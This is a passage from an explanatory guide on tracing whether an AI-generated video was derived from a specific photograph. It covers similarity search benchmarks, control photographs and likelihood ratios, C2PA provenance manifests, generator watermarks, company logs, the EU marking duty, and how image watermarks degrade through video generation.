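Wang and Yang trained their own network by giving each source image and all the frames made from it the same label, using 90,000 labels in all. It beat SSCD by an average of 7.2 points even on generators left out of its training. The drop from leaving a generator out ranged from zero for Pika to 17 points for I2VGen-XL.

In practice, tracing is harder than these scores suggest. The source image for a Pika video is a frame of that same video, so it already has the video's crop and size and has been through Pika's decoder. If the videos run at 24 frames per second, about one query in 72 would be the source frame itself. For the other four models, the source image was the actual input, but it was a video frame, not a twelve-megapixel phone picture. The million other pictures were chosen at random, so the test shows that SSCD can find the café photo among unrelated pictures,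 but it doesn't measure whether SSCD would rank that photo above the next shot the photographer took.

A search also fails if the source isn't in the collection. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) tested searches of the open web, where an investigator can find only what a search engine has indexed. For each doctored video, Google Lens searched for 16 frames and returned up to 160 links in total, which included the original video 26% of the time. Text searches for the people, places and events in the video found up to 60% of the originals, with at most six candidates examined per video. These searches were for videos, and search engines often don't index frames from the middle of a video, so a still photo on a public page might be easier to find. Neither method would find a photo from a private account.

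### When the collection contains near misses

In *Chameleon*, Liao, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller test that is closer to the café problem. They cut 600 five-second clips from real news broadcasts, speeches and product reviews, taking up to five from each longer video. Three commercial services, Runway, Jimeng and Kling, then generated a new video from the first and last frames of each clip and a written description. The task was to find the real clip behind each generated one.

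Before the search, Liao and colleagues removed 16 frames, or about half a second, from the start of each generated video, the end, or both. This removes the frames closest to the input, which a perceptual hash depends on most. The embeddings still did quite well. The best network, a version of DINO, ranked the true source first in 73% of cases, and the highest rate for ranking it in the top three was 90%. The better version of CLIP reached 68% and 88%.

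These scores come from 120 test videos, so 73% is 88 videos, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65% to 81%. The better networks differ by a handful of videos. Liao and colleagues ran each experiment once and don't state how many real clips the search covered, but it can't have been more than the 600 in the collection. Scoring 73% on so few clips is little evidence of how well a network would search millions of photos.

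This study is more informative about near misses because its collection contained them. For example, several clips showed the same reviewer in the same room in slightly different poses. Product reviews were the hardest category in which to rank the true source first. The best networks did so for 27 of 40 reviews, compared with 33 of 40 news clips, where studio layouts and text banners help. But every network tested put the true review clip in the top three at least 82.5% of the time, and speech clips usually did worse on that measure. So the reviews that shared a room and a reviewer mostly affected the order within the top three and seldom pushed the true clip out of it.

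The figures may not apply directly to photographs, for two reasons. The generators received both the first and the last frame, which ties the video to its source at both ends, whereas the café clip started from one picture. The sources were also clips, whose embeddings draw on five seconds of footage, while a photo captures a single instant.

### Generators that the network has not seen

The 17 points that Wang and Yang's network lost on I2VGen-XL suggest a general weakness, which Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied on still images in *Origin Identification for Text-Guided Image-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Their task, ID², is to find the original of a picture changed with a text prompt among a million candidates. They made two million training pictures from 100,000 originals with Stable Diffusion 2 alone, and tested on pictures from that generator and six others.

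Each generator's pictures have a distinctive look, and a small classifier could tell which of the seven generators had made a picture 95.9% of the time. A network trained on one generator's pictures learns to ignore that generator's look, but can fail on another's. Each query has one correct original, so mean average precision here is the average of 1 divided by the original's rank. One such network scored 87.1% on Stable Diffusion 2 but 30.5% on ColorfulXL. The public networks SSCD, DINOv2 and CLIP scored only 14.8%, 4.3% and 2.9%. Rewriting a picture from a prompt evidently changes it far more than animating it does.

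ID²'s solution uses the generator's own encoder, which turns a picture into a latent code. To edit a picture with code z, the generator mixes in noise ε,

z_t = √α · z + √(1 − α) · ε,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the original remains. The network then predicts the noise as ε̂, and removing it gives the new code z′. If one treats this as a single step,

z′ − z = √((1 − α)/α) · (ε − ε̂).

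The codes of the original and the edited picture thus differ only by the error in the noise prediction, which is scaled up if little of the original remained. That error should be small for a well-trained generator.

Wang and colleagues multiply the codes by a matrix W, trained to bring each edited picture close to its original and keep other pictures away. The code from Stable Diffusion 2 has 4,096 numbers, and training W on eight graphics processors took about ten minutes. On the six unseen generators, the codes scored 46.9% without W and 86.6% with it, which is 31.6 points more than the best ordinary similarity network. These scores are stronger evidence than the accompanying proof that such a matrix exists and carries over to other generators, because the proof relies on approximations. For example, an invertible matrix can make two codes exactly equal only if they were already equal.

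It is unclear whether this would work for video. W did almost as well on codes from the encoder of Open-Sora, a video generator, which is encouraging. But the derivation covers only edits that start from a noised version of the original. It doesn't cover InstructPix2Pix, which gives the encoded picture to the network as extra channels, much as Open-Sora 2.0 does with a photo, or IP-Adapter, which uses a picture as a guide to appearance, as in reference conditioning.

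### From a shortlist to one photograph

Embeddings are much better at producing a shortlist than at choosing from it. Copy-detection systems therefore usually have a second stage, which compares each shortlisted picture with the query in detail. *ILIAS* (2025), a benchmark for finding a particular object among 100 million pictures, suggests how much this stage could help. SigLIP, which, like CLIP, was trained on pictures and text, scored 28.9% with its own ranking. A perfect reordering of its top thousand results would have raised this to 56.0%. Reordering by the similarity of local regions recovered part of the difference.

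Lu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection*, trained both stages and compared them on the same benchmark of edited copies. Their *descriptor* computes an embedding for each picture separately. Their *matcher* takes two pictures, cuts both into small patches, and compares every patch of one with every patch of the other. The descriptor scored 72.6% in micro average precision and the matcher 88.7%. With the threshold set so that nine in ten declared matches were right, the descriptor found 68.4% of the copies and the matcher 83.9%.

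Part of this comes from training the matcher on patches known to correspond. Lu and colleagues recorded where each pixel went during every edit, so they knew, for instance, that 48% of a patch in the copy came from one patch of the original and 12% from another. Earlier methods guessed the pairs from similarity, which goes wrong when a picture contains two similar objects, such as identical cups. A matcher must run separately on each pair of pictures, which is slow in a large search but not a problem for the woman's one clip and four photos.

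An investigator can do the same by eye, or with software that matches distinctive points between the two pictures and checks whether a single shift, rotation or change of scale accounts for most of the matches. Enlarged crops work best because many of these networks shrink every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves a napkin that takes up 4% of the picture's width about nine pixels wide. The details should also be large enough to have survived the generator's encoder.

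Background objects, folds and shadows each help with a different comparison. A generator disturbs the background least, so the sign and the chairs may still be in place in the last second of the clip. But they can't distinguish the four shots from each other unless somebody moved them between shots. The folds in the jacket change whenever the woman shifts in her seat, so they can distinguish the shots, though only in the opening frames, before the model starts to move the sleeve. Shadows move too slowly to help within a burst, but they can rule out a photo taken at the same table an hour later.

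Suppose a passer-by is visible through the window only in the second photo, and the clip opens with the same figure in the same place. A model is very unlikely to generate the same figure there by chance, so this is strong evidence that the clip came from the second photo. If the clip has no passer-by, that is weaker evidence against the second photo, because the model could have dropped the figure or the user could have edited it out. The most useful details are those that differ between the candidate photos, and it makes sense to list them before looking at the clip so that it doesn't influence the choice.

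The other shots can also help identify genuine footage. If her friend filmed the scene, the video should include the moments shown in all four photos, with the passer-by entering and leaving at the right times. A clip generated from the first photo will almost certainly get the next three seconds wrong, because that photo contains no information about them.

Face recognition can identify the woman but not the source photo, because its developers train it to give one person the same embedding in any photo, whatever the light, clothes, background or year. It therefore discards nearly everything that distinguishes one photo of her from another. Wang and Yang trained their network with CosFace, a method designed for face recognition, but gave each source image, rather than each person, its own label, so the network learned to distinguish pictures instead of people. A face match can still collect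 every photo of the woman from her feed or rule out a photo of someone else, but choosing among the collected photos requires other evidence.

### Choosing and scoring control photographs

A high score for the café photo means little until the investigator compares it with the scores of control photographs, which are known not to be the source. The best controls are the two shots from the café that nobody posted, provided they never left her friend's phone, because whoever made the clip could not have used them. Somebody could have used the second shot she posted, so it is a rival candidate and not a control.

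Most cases offer no such burst, and the investigator has to find controls elsewhere. *Benchmarking unsupervised near-duplicate image detection* (2019) takes pictures that have no near-duplicate in a large collection, measures their distance to every other picture in it, and keeps the closest ones as the hardest non-matches. If a threshold rejects these, it will probably reject the rest of the collection. The investigator has to repeat the search for each embedding, because the closest pictures under CLIP are different from those under SSCD. For the café clip, the controls would be photos of other women at other window tables, which are harder to rule out than random photos but easier than the next shot in a burst.

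The controls need the same treatment as the alleged source, with the same crops, mirroring and number of frames. If the alleged source is a small copy from Instagram and the controls are full-size files from a camera roll, the scores may differ because of file quality alone.

A simple way to use the scores is to rank the photo against the controls. If the photo were no more likely than any of 19 controls to resemble the clip, it would score higher than all of them by chance one time in 20. That assumption often fails, because someone suspected the photo precisely because it resembled the clip. Unposted shots from the same burst are fairer controls, since they resemble the clip for the same reasons.

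Pizzi and colleagues build a similar comparison into the score. From the similarity between a query and a candidate, they subtract a multiple of the query's average similarity to its nearest neighbours in a set of background pictures. With made-up numbers and a multiple of 1, a photo that scores 0.88 against the clip would have an adjusted score of 0.58 if the background pictures averaged 0.30. If the background pictures were the other café shots and averaged 0.86, the adjusted score would be 0.02. They warn that the adjustment can hide matches to content that resembles the background. That is appropriate in a dispute over a burst, because a score that the neighbouring shots share is not evidence for any one of them.

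The closest method to a finished test of derivation exists only for still images. *EditTrack* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI editor made a suspicious picture from a given base picture. The system writes a prompt from captions of the two pictures and has each of five candidate editors apply it to both. If one of these editors made the suspicious picture from the base picture, that editor should turn the base picture into something very similar to the suspicious picture and leave the suspicious picture nearly unchanged. Six similarity measures for each of the ten re-edited pictures give 60 numbers, which a small classifier uses to decide whether there was an edit and which editor made it.

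EditTrack classified 98.3% of test pairs correctly overall. Of the 100 control pairs, each made of two frames from the same video, it correctly rejected 98. A simpler variant that judged each editor separately rejected only 61. The frames in these pairs are close in content, but neither had been through an AI editor, so the classifier could reject a pair merely because the suspicious picture showed no sign of editing. EditTrack's tests don't include a harder control, in which an editor made the suspicious picture from the neighbouring frame. EditTrack was also less reliable with an editor missing from its training. It caught 91% of that editor's pictures, but flagged about 22% of the pairs in which the suspicious picture did not come from the base picture.

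Jiang and colleagues leave video for future work, and re-running a video generator may not reproduce the same video. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026) reports a test in which identical requests with identical random seeds went to six commercial models through a reseller, about three hours apart. None of the 18 pairs reached the audit's preset threshold for a successful repeat, a structural similarity of 0.90. The highest score was 0.876, and each model had at least one pair below 0.48. The audit didn't test the vendors' own services directly.

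A single re-run that fails to reproduce the café clip is therefore no evidence against derivation. A more informative test would be to run the suspected generator many times from the alleged source and equally often from each control, then check which group of clips is closest to the disputed one. If the disputed video is sexual, the test would need a harmless prompt, since otherwise the investigation would produce more of the material the woman is complaining about.

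### What a score is worth

To express a score as evidence, the investigator needs to know how often it occurs when the photo is the source and how often when it isn't. The ratio of the two is the *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = P(score | the photo is the source) / P(score | it is not).

The figures in this example are invented. The investigator collects bursts of photos from many people, generates videos from one shot in each burst, and scores every video against its true source and against the neighbouring shots, which serve as controls. A score of 0.85 or more occurs for 80% of the true sources and 4% of the controls. The café photo reaches that score, so the likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.04 = 20.

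The ratio doesn't say how probable it is that the clip came from the photo. That also depends on the odds before the test, which the ratio multiplies:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

If other evidence had left the odds even that the photo was the source, the test raises them to 20 to 1, a probability of 20/21, or about 95%. If the photo instead came up in a search through a feed and its public copies, and its odds beforehand were 1 to 1,000, the test raises them to 20 to 1,000, a probability of about 2%. The probability stays low because about 40 of 1,000 wrong photos (4%) would reach the score, while the true source would add less than one more on average. A photo picked out by the search is therefore most probably one of the 40 wrong photos.

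The ratio depends on which photos the investigator used as controls, since they define what "not the source" means. With random holiday pictures instead of neighbouring shots, the 4% might fall to 0.01% and the ratio rise to 8,000 for the same photo and clip. Both ratios can be correct, but the larger one compares the café photo with a random picture, so it doesn't help if the man who posted the clip claims that he used his own photo, taken at the same table a second later.

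The number of controls matters too. If the 4% comes from 2 controls out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 14%, and the ratio between about 6 and 160. If it comes from 40 out of 1,000, the ratio would be between 15 and 28. Photos from one burst are so alike that they hardly count as separate controls, so the number of bursts matters more than the number of photos.

Treating every score above 0.85 alike also wastes information and can mislead. Scores just above the line might occur for 5% of true sources and 2% of controls, a ratio of 2.5, while scores near the top might occur for 10% of true sources and 0.1% of controls, a ratio of 100. With enough test videos, the investigator can estimate the ratio for the photo's actual score.

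The ratios from PDQ, DINO and SSCD for the same clip can't simply be multiplied together, because their errors are not independent. A neighbouring shot with the same composition is likely to produce a false match on all three. The investigator can instead combine the three scores into one and measure how often sources and controls reach that score. The passer-by in the window is better additional evidence, since a figure that small doesn't register in PDQ and may barely register in the embeddings.

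## Reading provenance records attached to the video

A provenance record, if the file still has one, may list the photo as an input, whereas hashes and embeddings estimate how alike the video and the photo are. The woman from the café should therefore look for a record before anyone computes a similarity score. She should check the earliest copy of the clip she can get, because later copies often lack the record.

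The main standard for such records is Content Credentials, an open specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA has more than 500 members, according to its *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026). According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), in October 2023 Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to write these records, Adobe builds support for them into its Creative Cloud programs, and image generators attach them to their output.

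### What a manifest contains

The record for one file is a *manifest*. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a white paper for developers, describes its three parts. *Assertions* are statements about the file, such as which program created it and when. The *claim* refers to the assertions and includes a hash of each. The *signature* covers the claim. The signer makes it with a private key, which a certificate ties to the signer's name. If someone alters an assertion, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim, and altering the claim invalidates the signature.

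One assertion ties the record to the file with a cryptographic hash of the file's contents. An MP4 video consists of labelled blocks of data called boxes. The hashing software leaves out the box that holds the manifest, which can't contain its own hash, and a few others on a list. In the basic case described in C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the specification, it then computes

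h = H(o₁ ‖ d₁ ‖ o₂ ‖ d₂ ‖ …),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, dᵢ is the data of the i-th remaining top-level box, oᵢ is the position of that box in the file, and ‖ means that one follows the other. Because the positions are part of the input, nobody can move a box without changing h. A validator recomputes h and rejects the manifest if the result differs, so compressing the video again is enough to break the tie.

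A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it, but the signer could still be wrong. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing the signature as an assurance that the signed information is accurate. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) is more careful, explaining that the specification guarantees only that validators can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers. Ordinary metadata, such as a date, can fall outside the hash, so an investigator should take dates from the signed assertions.

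An *ingredient* is an assertion about an earlier file that went into making this one. Its relationship field has one of three values:

- *parentOf* means that the new file is a version of the earlier one. In an example from C2PA's implementation guidance, a newspaper crops a photojournalist's picture and lists the original as the parent.
- *componentOf* means that the earlier file is one of several parts of the new one, such as a picture in a collage.
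- *inputTo* means that the earlier file went into a computational process, such as an AI model, that led to the new one.

A componentOf entry for the café photo could mean only that a slideshow displays it for two seconds. The third value, inputTo, nearly matches the definition of derivation, but it doesn't distinguish first-frame conditioning from reference conditioning unless the signer adds a description. It can also refer to a model's training data, so it could in principle cover a model fine-tuned on a whole feed.

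### A signed café clip, field by field

Suppose a commercial generator made the café clip, signed it, and listed the uploaded photo as an inputTo ingredient. The woman has the file exactly as the generator delivered it. The values in the table are invented.

| Field | Value | What she can verify | What depends on the signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | The generator company | The company's key signed the claim, and nobody has changed it since | That the company's software fills in records correctly |
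| Hash of the video | A 32-byte number | Her copy has the same contents as the file the company signed, apart from the excluded parts | Nothing more |
| Creation time and software | 14 March 2026, 21:07; the model's name | A time-stamp from an outside authority, if there is one, shows that the signature existed by a certain time | The stated time of creation and the model |
| Source type | Made by a trained model | Nothing directly | That the clip is AI-made |
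| Ingredient: relationship | inputTo | Nothing directly | That the user gave this picture to the model |
| Ingredient: title | IMG_4471.jpg | Whether her file has the same name | Where the name came from |
| Ingredient: thumbnail | A small picture | Whether it looks like her photo | That it shows the uploaded picture |
| Ingredient: data | A copy of the photo, or a link to one with its hash | Whether the copy is identical to her file | That this was the file the model received |
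| Ingredient: manifest | The photo's own record, if it had one | Who signed the photo, and whether the record belongs to her file | That this was the photo the model received |

A record's claim that a video was made from a particular photo depends on trusting the signer, because nothing in the video file can prove what the model received. An entry signed by the company that runs the video generator deserves considerable trust. Its software fills in the entry automatically for every customer, before any dispute exists, and the company has no obvious reason to list a photo that nobody uploaded. An entry signed by an unknown person's editing program deserves much less trust. Somebody might also forge a record or obtain a certificate improperly.

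A C2PA record that gives a video's source type as fully generated media doesn't rule out a source photo. C2PA defines that type as media made "without the direct use of pre-existing media assets as primary inputs", so a clip that opens with a real photo seems to fit better under the type for photographs combined with AI-generated imagery. But developers may well choose either type for such a clip.

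The value of the ingredient entry also depends on how much of it the signer filled in. The schema in version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* requires only the relationship field in the newest kind of ingredient entry. The title, thumbnail, copy of the data and link to the photo's manifest are optional. A valid record could therefore show that a picture went into the model without identifying which one.

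### Testing whether the listed photo is the one in hand

The test is most conclusive if the photo had its own manifest, for example from a camera that signs its pictures. The generator should then copy that manifest into the video's record and link to it from the ingredient. The copied manifest has a unique label and contains a hash of the photo's file. A validator that has only the video can't check this hash, because the check requires the photo's file. The woman has that file, so she can compute its hash and compare. If the label and the hash both match those of her photo, the listed photo is hers.

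More likely, the man who made the clip saved the photo from Instagram, and the saved copy had no manifest. In that case, under the white paper's guidance, the signer should state what kind of source the picture was. A generator that receives a JPEG without a manifest has little way to determine this, so an entry calling the picture a real photograph may be a guess. The missing manifest doesn't invalidate the video's record. Under version 2.3, a validator reports nothing about it if the relationship is inputTo. The white paper, which follows version 2.4, calls for a notice of unknown provenance, but that notice is no reason to distrust the rest of the record.

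If the ingredient includes a copy of the picture, she can compare its SHA-256 hash with those of her own files, including the versions that Instagram delivers. A match shows that the files are identical and may show which copy the man used, which comparing the video with the photo can rarely do. Without a match, she can still compare the two pictures by eye or by perceptual hash. This is much easier than comparing a video frame with a photo, because no generator has redrawn either picture. A full-size copy still shows the strand of hair and the slight tilt of the head, which the generator's encoder might discard, so she should be able to distinguish even the four shots from the burst.

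A thumbnail is less useful. It would rule out an unrelated photo, but at 100 or 200 pixels across it might not distinguish between consecutive shots. A title such as IMG_4471.jpg is even less useful, because many phones have produced a file with that name. The developer documentation of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led project, also describes identifiers that come from the picture's editing metadata. These could identify one version of a file, but only if that metadata survived in both copies.

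A complete record can also contain the text prompt, the random seed and the generator's settings, each as a further inputTo ingredient. An investigator can use these to rerun the model on the café photo and the control photographs under the original conditions. The audit of commercial video services described earlier found that reusing the same seed did not reproduce clips, so rerunning is more promising with an open model that the investigator can run in the same version and on the same hardware.

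The woman needs to keep the video file itself, because an opposing expert can't verify a manifest from a printout or screenshot. Many programs display a manifest as readable text, and C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* describes its own readable format as "not independently verifiable".

### Whether generators list the photo

C2PA's white paper says that a generator should record a reference image as an inputTo ingredient, but this guidance is not a binding part of the standard. C2PA's announcement of the paper says only that reference images "can be recorded". A developer may therefore sign a video and mark it as AI-made without recording the photo.

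A company has good reasons to leave the source photo out of the manifest. The white paper warns that prompts and other inputs may contain personal information. An embedded photo would travel with every intact copy of the clip, and the specification says that embedded data also carries over into the record of any later file that uses the clip as an ingredient. If the clip is sexual, anyone sharing it with the manifest intact would also distribute the woman's original photo. Embedded copies also make files larger. A company could avoid both problems by storing only a hash or a link, though a hash would be useful only if she had exactly the same version of the file.

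OpenAI's and Google's public checking tools examine the output, and neither company describes its tool as a way to find the input picture. OpenAI's checker looks for C2PA metadata and for SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, in files that ChatGPT, Codex or OpenAI's API may have generated, and it reports which of the two it found. It accepts images and audio but lists no video format. Google opened a public detector in October 2026. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) describes the detector's purpose as showing whether content came from Google's AI or from partners' tools. To see an ingredient, the woman needs a validator that displays the whole manifest.

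To find out what records a suspected service attaches to its videos, an investigator should animate a harmless photo with it, download the clip and read the manifest, rather than guess from the generator's name. The result may differ between the website and the API and may change with a software update, so the test should use the same route as the suspected clip and take place soon after that clip appears. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer doesn't have to attach a signed manifest.

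### What remains after an upload

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths remove the provenance record. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) says more cautiously that some social media sites remove it, and *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) adds that platforms that re-encode uploads may not preserve it. None of the three gives rates for individual platforms, and practice may be changing. TikTok announced in July 2026 that it was joining C2PA's steering committee (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026), but this doesn't show that a video downloaded from TikTok still has its manifest.

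The woman can find this out for the platform in question by uploading a signed test clip, downloading it from another account, and checking whether the platform shows a label, whether the downloaded file has a manifest, and whether the manifest passes validation. The three results can differ. For example, a platform could read the record on upload, show viewers an "AI-generated" label, and then serve a re-encoded file without the record. She would know from the label that a generator was involved, but the entry naming her photo would be gone.

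A platform that re-encodes a video and wants to preserve its history has to sign a new manifest that lists the upload as its parent, because the hash in the old manifest no longer matches the file. The investigator would then follow the chain from the platform's version to the generator's video and from there to the photo. Validators are built to follow this chain, since the specification requires them to work through the manifests of all ingredients, and of those ingredients' own ingredients.

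A missing record can sometimes be recovered, because C2PA allows signers to keep a manifest outside the file, for example on a server. A *soft binding* links a copy of the video to the stored manifest through the video's content instead of its exact bytes. It can be a watermark that holds a pointer to the manifest, or a fingerprint, such as a perceptual hash, that the recovery service looks up in a database. *Media Integrity and Authentication* describes the best watermarks as reliable enough to hold such a pointer. The service can return only what the signer stored, so if the original record didn't list the photo, the recovered one won't either.

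The signature on the recovered record is as strong as before, but the record's link to the clip is now weaker. The file hash belongs to the generator's original and can't match the woman's copy, so she is relying on the watermark reader or on a one-to-many fingerprint search, which has its own false-match rate. When a program adds a recovered manifest to a new record as the parent, the specification requires it to flag the soft binding and name the matching method, so that later readers can see how the link was made.

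A fingerprint search could return the wrong record for an image-to-video clip, because two clips made from the same photo may open with almost the same frame. If both records list that photo, the error would matter little for deciding whether the video was derived from it. The error would matter if the returned record belonged to a clip made from the next shot in the burst, because that record would list a different photo.

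### What a generator's watermark shows

A generator can also add a watermark to its video that is separate from any manifest. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's SynthID, which works on images, video, audio and text. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a matching detector should still read the watermark after cropping, compression, filtering or a screenshot. This makes it more durable than a manifest, which a screenshot removes.

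Voss (2026), in *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content*, reports that Google's public SynthID detector now also recognises media from OpenAI and Nvidia models, and that it can locate the marked regions in a partly edited image. It finds marks only from Google and the partners that have adopted SynthID, so it would return no result for a clip from any other generator.

A detected watermark in the café clip would be strong evidence against the explanation that the woman's friend filmed her that afternoon. The investigator should still check that the mark covers the whole clip, because an AI edit to one part of genuine footage might leave a mark there. The watermark gives no evidence about which photo was the source, because the generator would add it equally to a clip made from the other photo she posted, a stranger's photo, or a text prompt alone. It does identify a company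 that may have kept the photo. If the woman had put her own mark into the photo before posting it, and that mark survived the generator, it could point to the photo.

### Asking the company for its logs

To animate a photo on a company's servers, the user has to upload it. The company may then keep the uploaded file, the prompt, the finished video, the time of the request and the account used. If it does, its logs can settle the question better than any comparison of the video with the photo, because the investigator can compare the uploaded file directly with the woman's files. The logs also work when the clip carries little trace of the photo. The ferry clip, for instance, contains none of the café, but the logs could still show that the café photo was the input.

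These records can be hard to get. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* notes that they raise privacy concerns, require cooperation from companies that may operate in other jurisdictions, and don't exist when somebody runs an open model locally. The woman generally can't demand another customer's uploads. She would need a court order or subpoena in a lawsuit, or a police investigation, and the company might resist a request that is too broad.

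A company may delete uploads after a set period or when the customer closes the account, so her lawyer can ask it at once to preserve the material and obtain the order afterwards. The request should include the clip, the approximate date and the photo, because a company can search for a file's hash much more easily than for a description of the image. If the clip came from an app that uses another company's model, the model's developer may know only that the app sent a request, while the app's operator knows which customer made it, so she should write to both.

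An empty result needs the same care as a missing manifest. "We found no upload matching this file" could mean that the company deleted the file, that the man cropped the photo before uploading it, or that he used another service. The result would be much more informative if the company also stated that it keeps all uploads for a year and that it searched for similar pictures as well as identical files.

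### What the EU marking duty requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text as artificially generated or manipulated, in a machine-readable format. Professional users of AI must also disclose deepfakes. Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026) gives the start date as 2 August 2026, but BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* appeared on 2 December. The later date is probably the end of a grace period for generators already on the market in August. Both dates have passed, so the marking duty should now apply to both old and new generators.

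The marking duty applies to the output, so a provider could comply by marking the café clip as AI-made. Nothing in the article requires it to record or disclose the source photo. The disclosure duty wouldn't help the woman much if the man made the clip privately, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The marking duty should still help her indirectly, because if more generators mark their videos, she is more likely to find out that a clip is generated and which company to ask.

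### How much a record counts for, and a missing one

A missing record is much weaker evidence than a record that names the photo. Suppose, with invented figures, that the generators list the uploaded photo for 30% of clips and that one record in ten survives until the clip reaches the woman. Then 3% of the clips that came from her photo have a record naming it. If the record is missing, the likelihood ratio is about 0.97 / 1, so a 50% probability that the clip came from her photo falls only to 49%.

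Suppose also that a valid record wrongly names a photo once in 100,000 clips that came from something else. A valid record naming her photo then has a likelihood ratio of 0.03 / 0.00001 = 3,000, which turns even prior odds into a probability above 99.9% and prior odds of 1 to 1,000 into a probability of 75%. The result depends heavily on the rate of wrong records, which she can't estimate from control photographs because it reflects how well the signer runs its system and protects its key. The calculation also assumes that she has confirmed the listed picture is hers.

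According to *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, a missing record would be suspicious only if provenance tools covered all content, real and synthetic, and every host preserved the records. At present most genuine videos on a platform presumably have no record either, so a platform that treated a missing record as a warning sign would mostly flag genuine videos.

If a record is present but doesn't list the café photo, its meaning depends on whether the service normally lists uploaded pictures. If a test shows that the service lists every uploaded picture, a valid record with a text prompt and no picture suggests that the video was generated from text alone. The same record from a service that never lists pictures is not evidence either way. A valid record that lists a different picture, such as another woman's portrait, is strong evidence that the video came from that picture. The investigator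 should still look at that picture, because it may be an edited version of the café photo, with the sign cropped out and someone else's face in place of hers.

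## Marking a photograph in advance so that a video made from it can be traced

Before posting a photo, its owner can embed a watermark in it. Software generates a random message, typically 32 or 100 bits long, and a neural network writes it into the photo through pixel changes too small for a viewer to notice. The owner keeps a record of the message with the photo. If a suspicious video turns up, an investigator runs a second network on its frames to extract a message, then counts how many bits match the recorded one.

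A mark that survives the generator can help identify a video's source when hashes and embeddings can't. Suppose the woman had marked each of the two café shots she posted with a different message. The two pictures look nearly the same, but their messages would differ in about half of their bits, so a readable mark would show which shot the man used. She could also mark the copy on a private account differently from the public one. If her friend had filmed the scene, the video would carry no mark. But a slideshow that displays her photo would carry it, so she would still have to check that a model generated the clip.

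### Why ordinary watermarks fade

Developers train most watermarks to survive cropping, compression and colour changes. In *WaTeRFlow*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, Jeong, In and colleagues (2025) tested how well such marks survive image-to-video generation. They marked 500 real photos with four existing methods and their own, animated them with a version of Stable Video Diffusion, and tried to read the mark in every frame. The table gives the *bit accuracy*, the share of bits read correctly, which would be 50% from guessing.

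| Method | Message length | Marked photo | Video frames | Video frames after H.264 compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-Wide | 100 bits | 99.99% | 63.40% | 63.28% |
| WAM | 32 bits | 99.90% | 63.87% | 63.27% |
| TrustMark | 100 bits | 99.92% | 73.76% | 73.31% |
| VINE | 100 bits | 99.99% | 73.92% | 73.75% |
| WaTeRFlow | 100 bits | 99.86% | 84.96% | 84.64% |

Robust-Wide is designed to survive editing by text instruction, but it still lost most of its signal. Compressing the finished video, as a platform might after an upload, lowered every method's score by less than one further point, so nearly all of the damage happens inside the generator.

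Part of that damage comes from the model's autoencoder (its encoder and decoder), which loses the fine detail where a watermark is easiest to hide. In *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured this loss in AI image editors. They added patterns to 1,000 pictures at low frequencies (broad changes in brightness), middle frequencies (medium detail) and high frequencies (fine texture), ran the editors on the pictures with and without the patterns, and compared the results. The editors removed most of the middle and high frequencies and left the low ones largely intact. Blurring had a similar effect, so the researchers trained their own watermark, VINE, on blurred pictures, which pushed its signal into the low frequencies.

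That works much less well for video. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with Stable Video Diffusion, the model weakened the patterns at nearly all frequencies until they were invisible. They attribute this to movement. The reading network looks for each part of the signal roughly where the marking network put it, but when a person turns their head or the camera drifts, the signal moves with the pixels. Even shifts of less than a pixel can disturb the reading.

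The pixels that the model makes up carry no mark, and they can fill more of the frame as the clip goes on.

An experiment in *WaTeRFlow* suggests that movement and new pixels damage the watermark more than compression does. Jeong and colleagues trained a variant of their watermark on edited images but not on video. It read 91.9% of the bits in the opening frame but averaged only 66.3% over the whole clip. Every frame, including the first, had been through the autoencoder.

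Cropping can also damage a mark, depending on where the method puts its signal. VINE places most of it near the edges. When Jeong and colleagues kept only the central 70% of the width and height of a photo marked with VINE, bit accuracy fell to 57% before any video was generated. TrustMark's accuracy was 98% in the centre but only 68% in the border. A generator that trims the top and bottom of a phone picture to fit a wider frame would therefore remove part of a VINE mark but do little damage to a TrustMark mark.

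### How many bits have to match

Whether 63% is good enough depends on how often an unrelated message would agree equally well. If each bit agrees with probability one half, the chance of at least m agreements in a message of k bits is

P = [C(k, m) + C(k, m + 1) + … + C(k, k)] / 2^k,

which is the same coin-toss calculation as for PDQ hashes. The last column of the next table multiplies this chance by one million, to show how many registered photos would match by accident in a search.

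| Message length | Bits that agree | Chance for an unrelated message | Accidental matches among a million photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 0.6% | about 6,000 |
| 100 | 74 | 1 in 1.2 million | 0.8 |
| 100 | 80 | 1 in 1.8 billion | 0.0006 |
| 100 | 85 | 1 in 4 trillion | 0.0000002 |
| 32 | 27 | 1 in 18,000 | 57 |
| 32 | 29 | 1 in 780,000 | 1.3 |
| 32 | 32 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 0.0002 |

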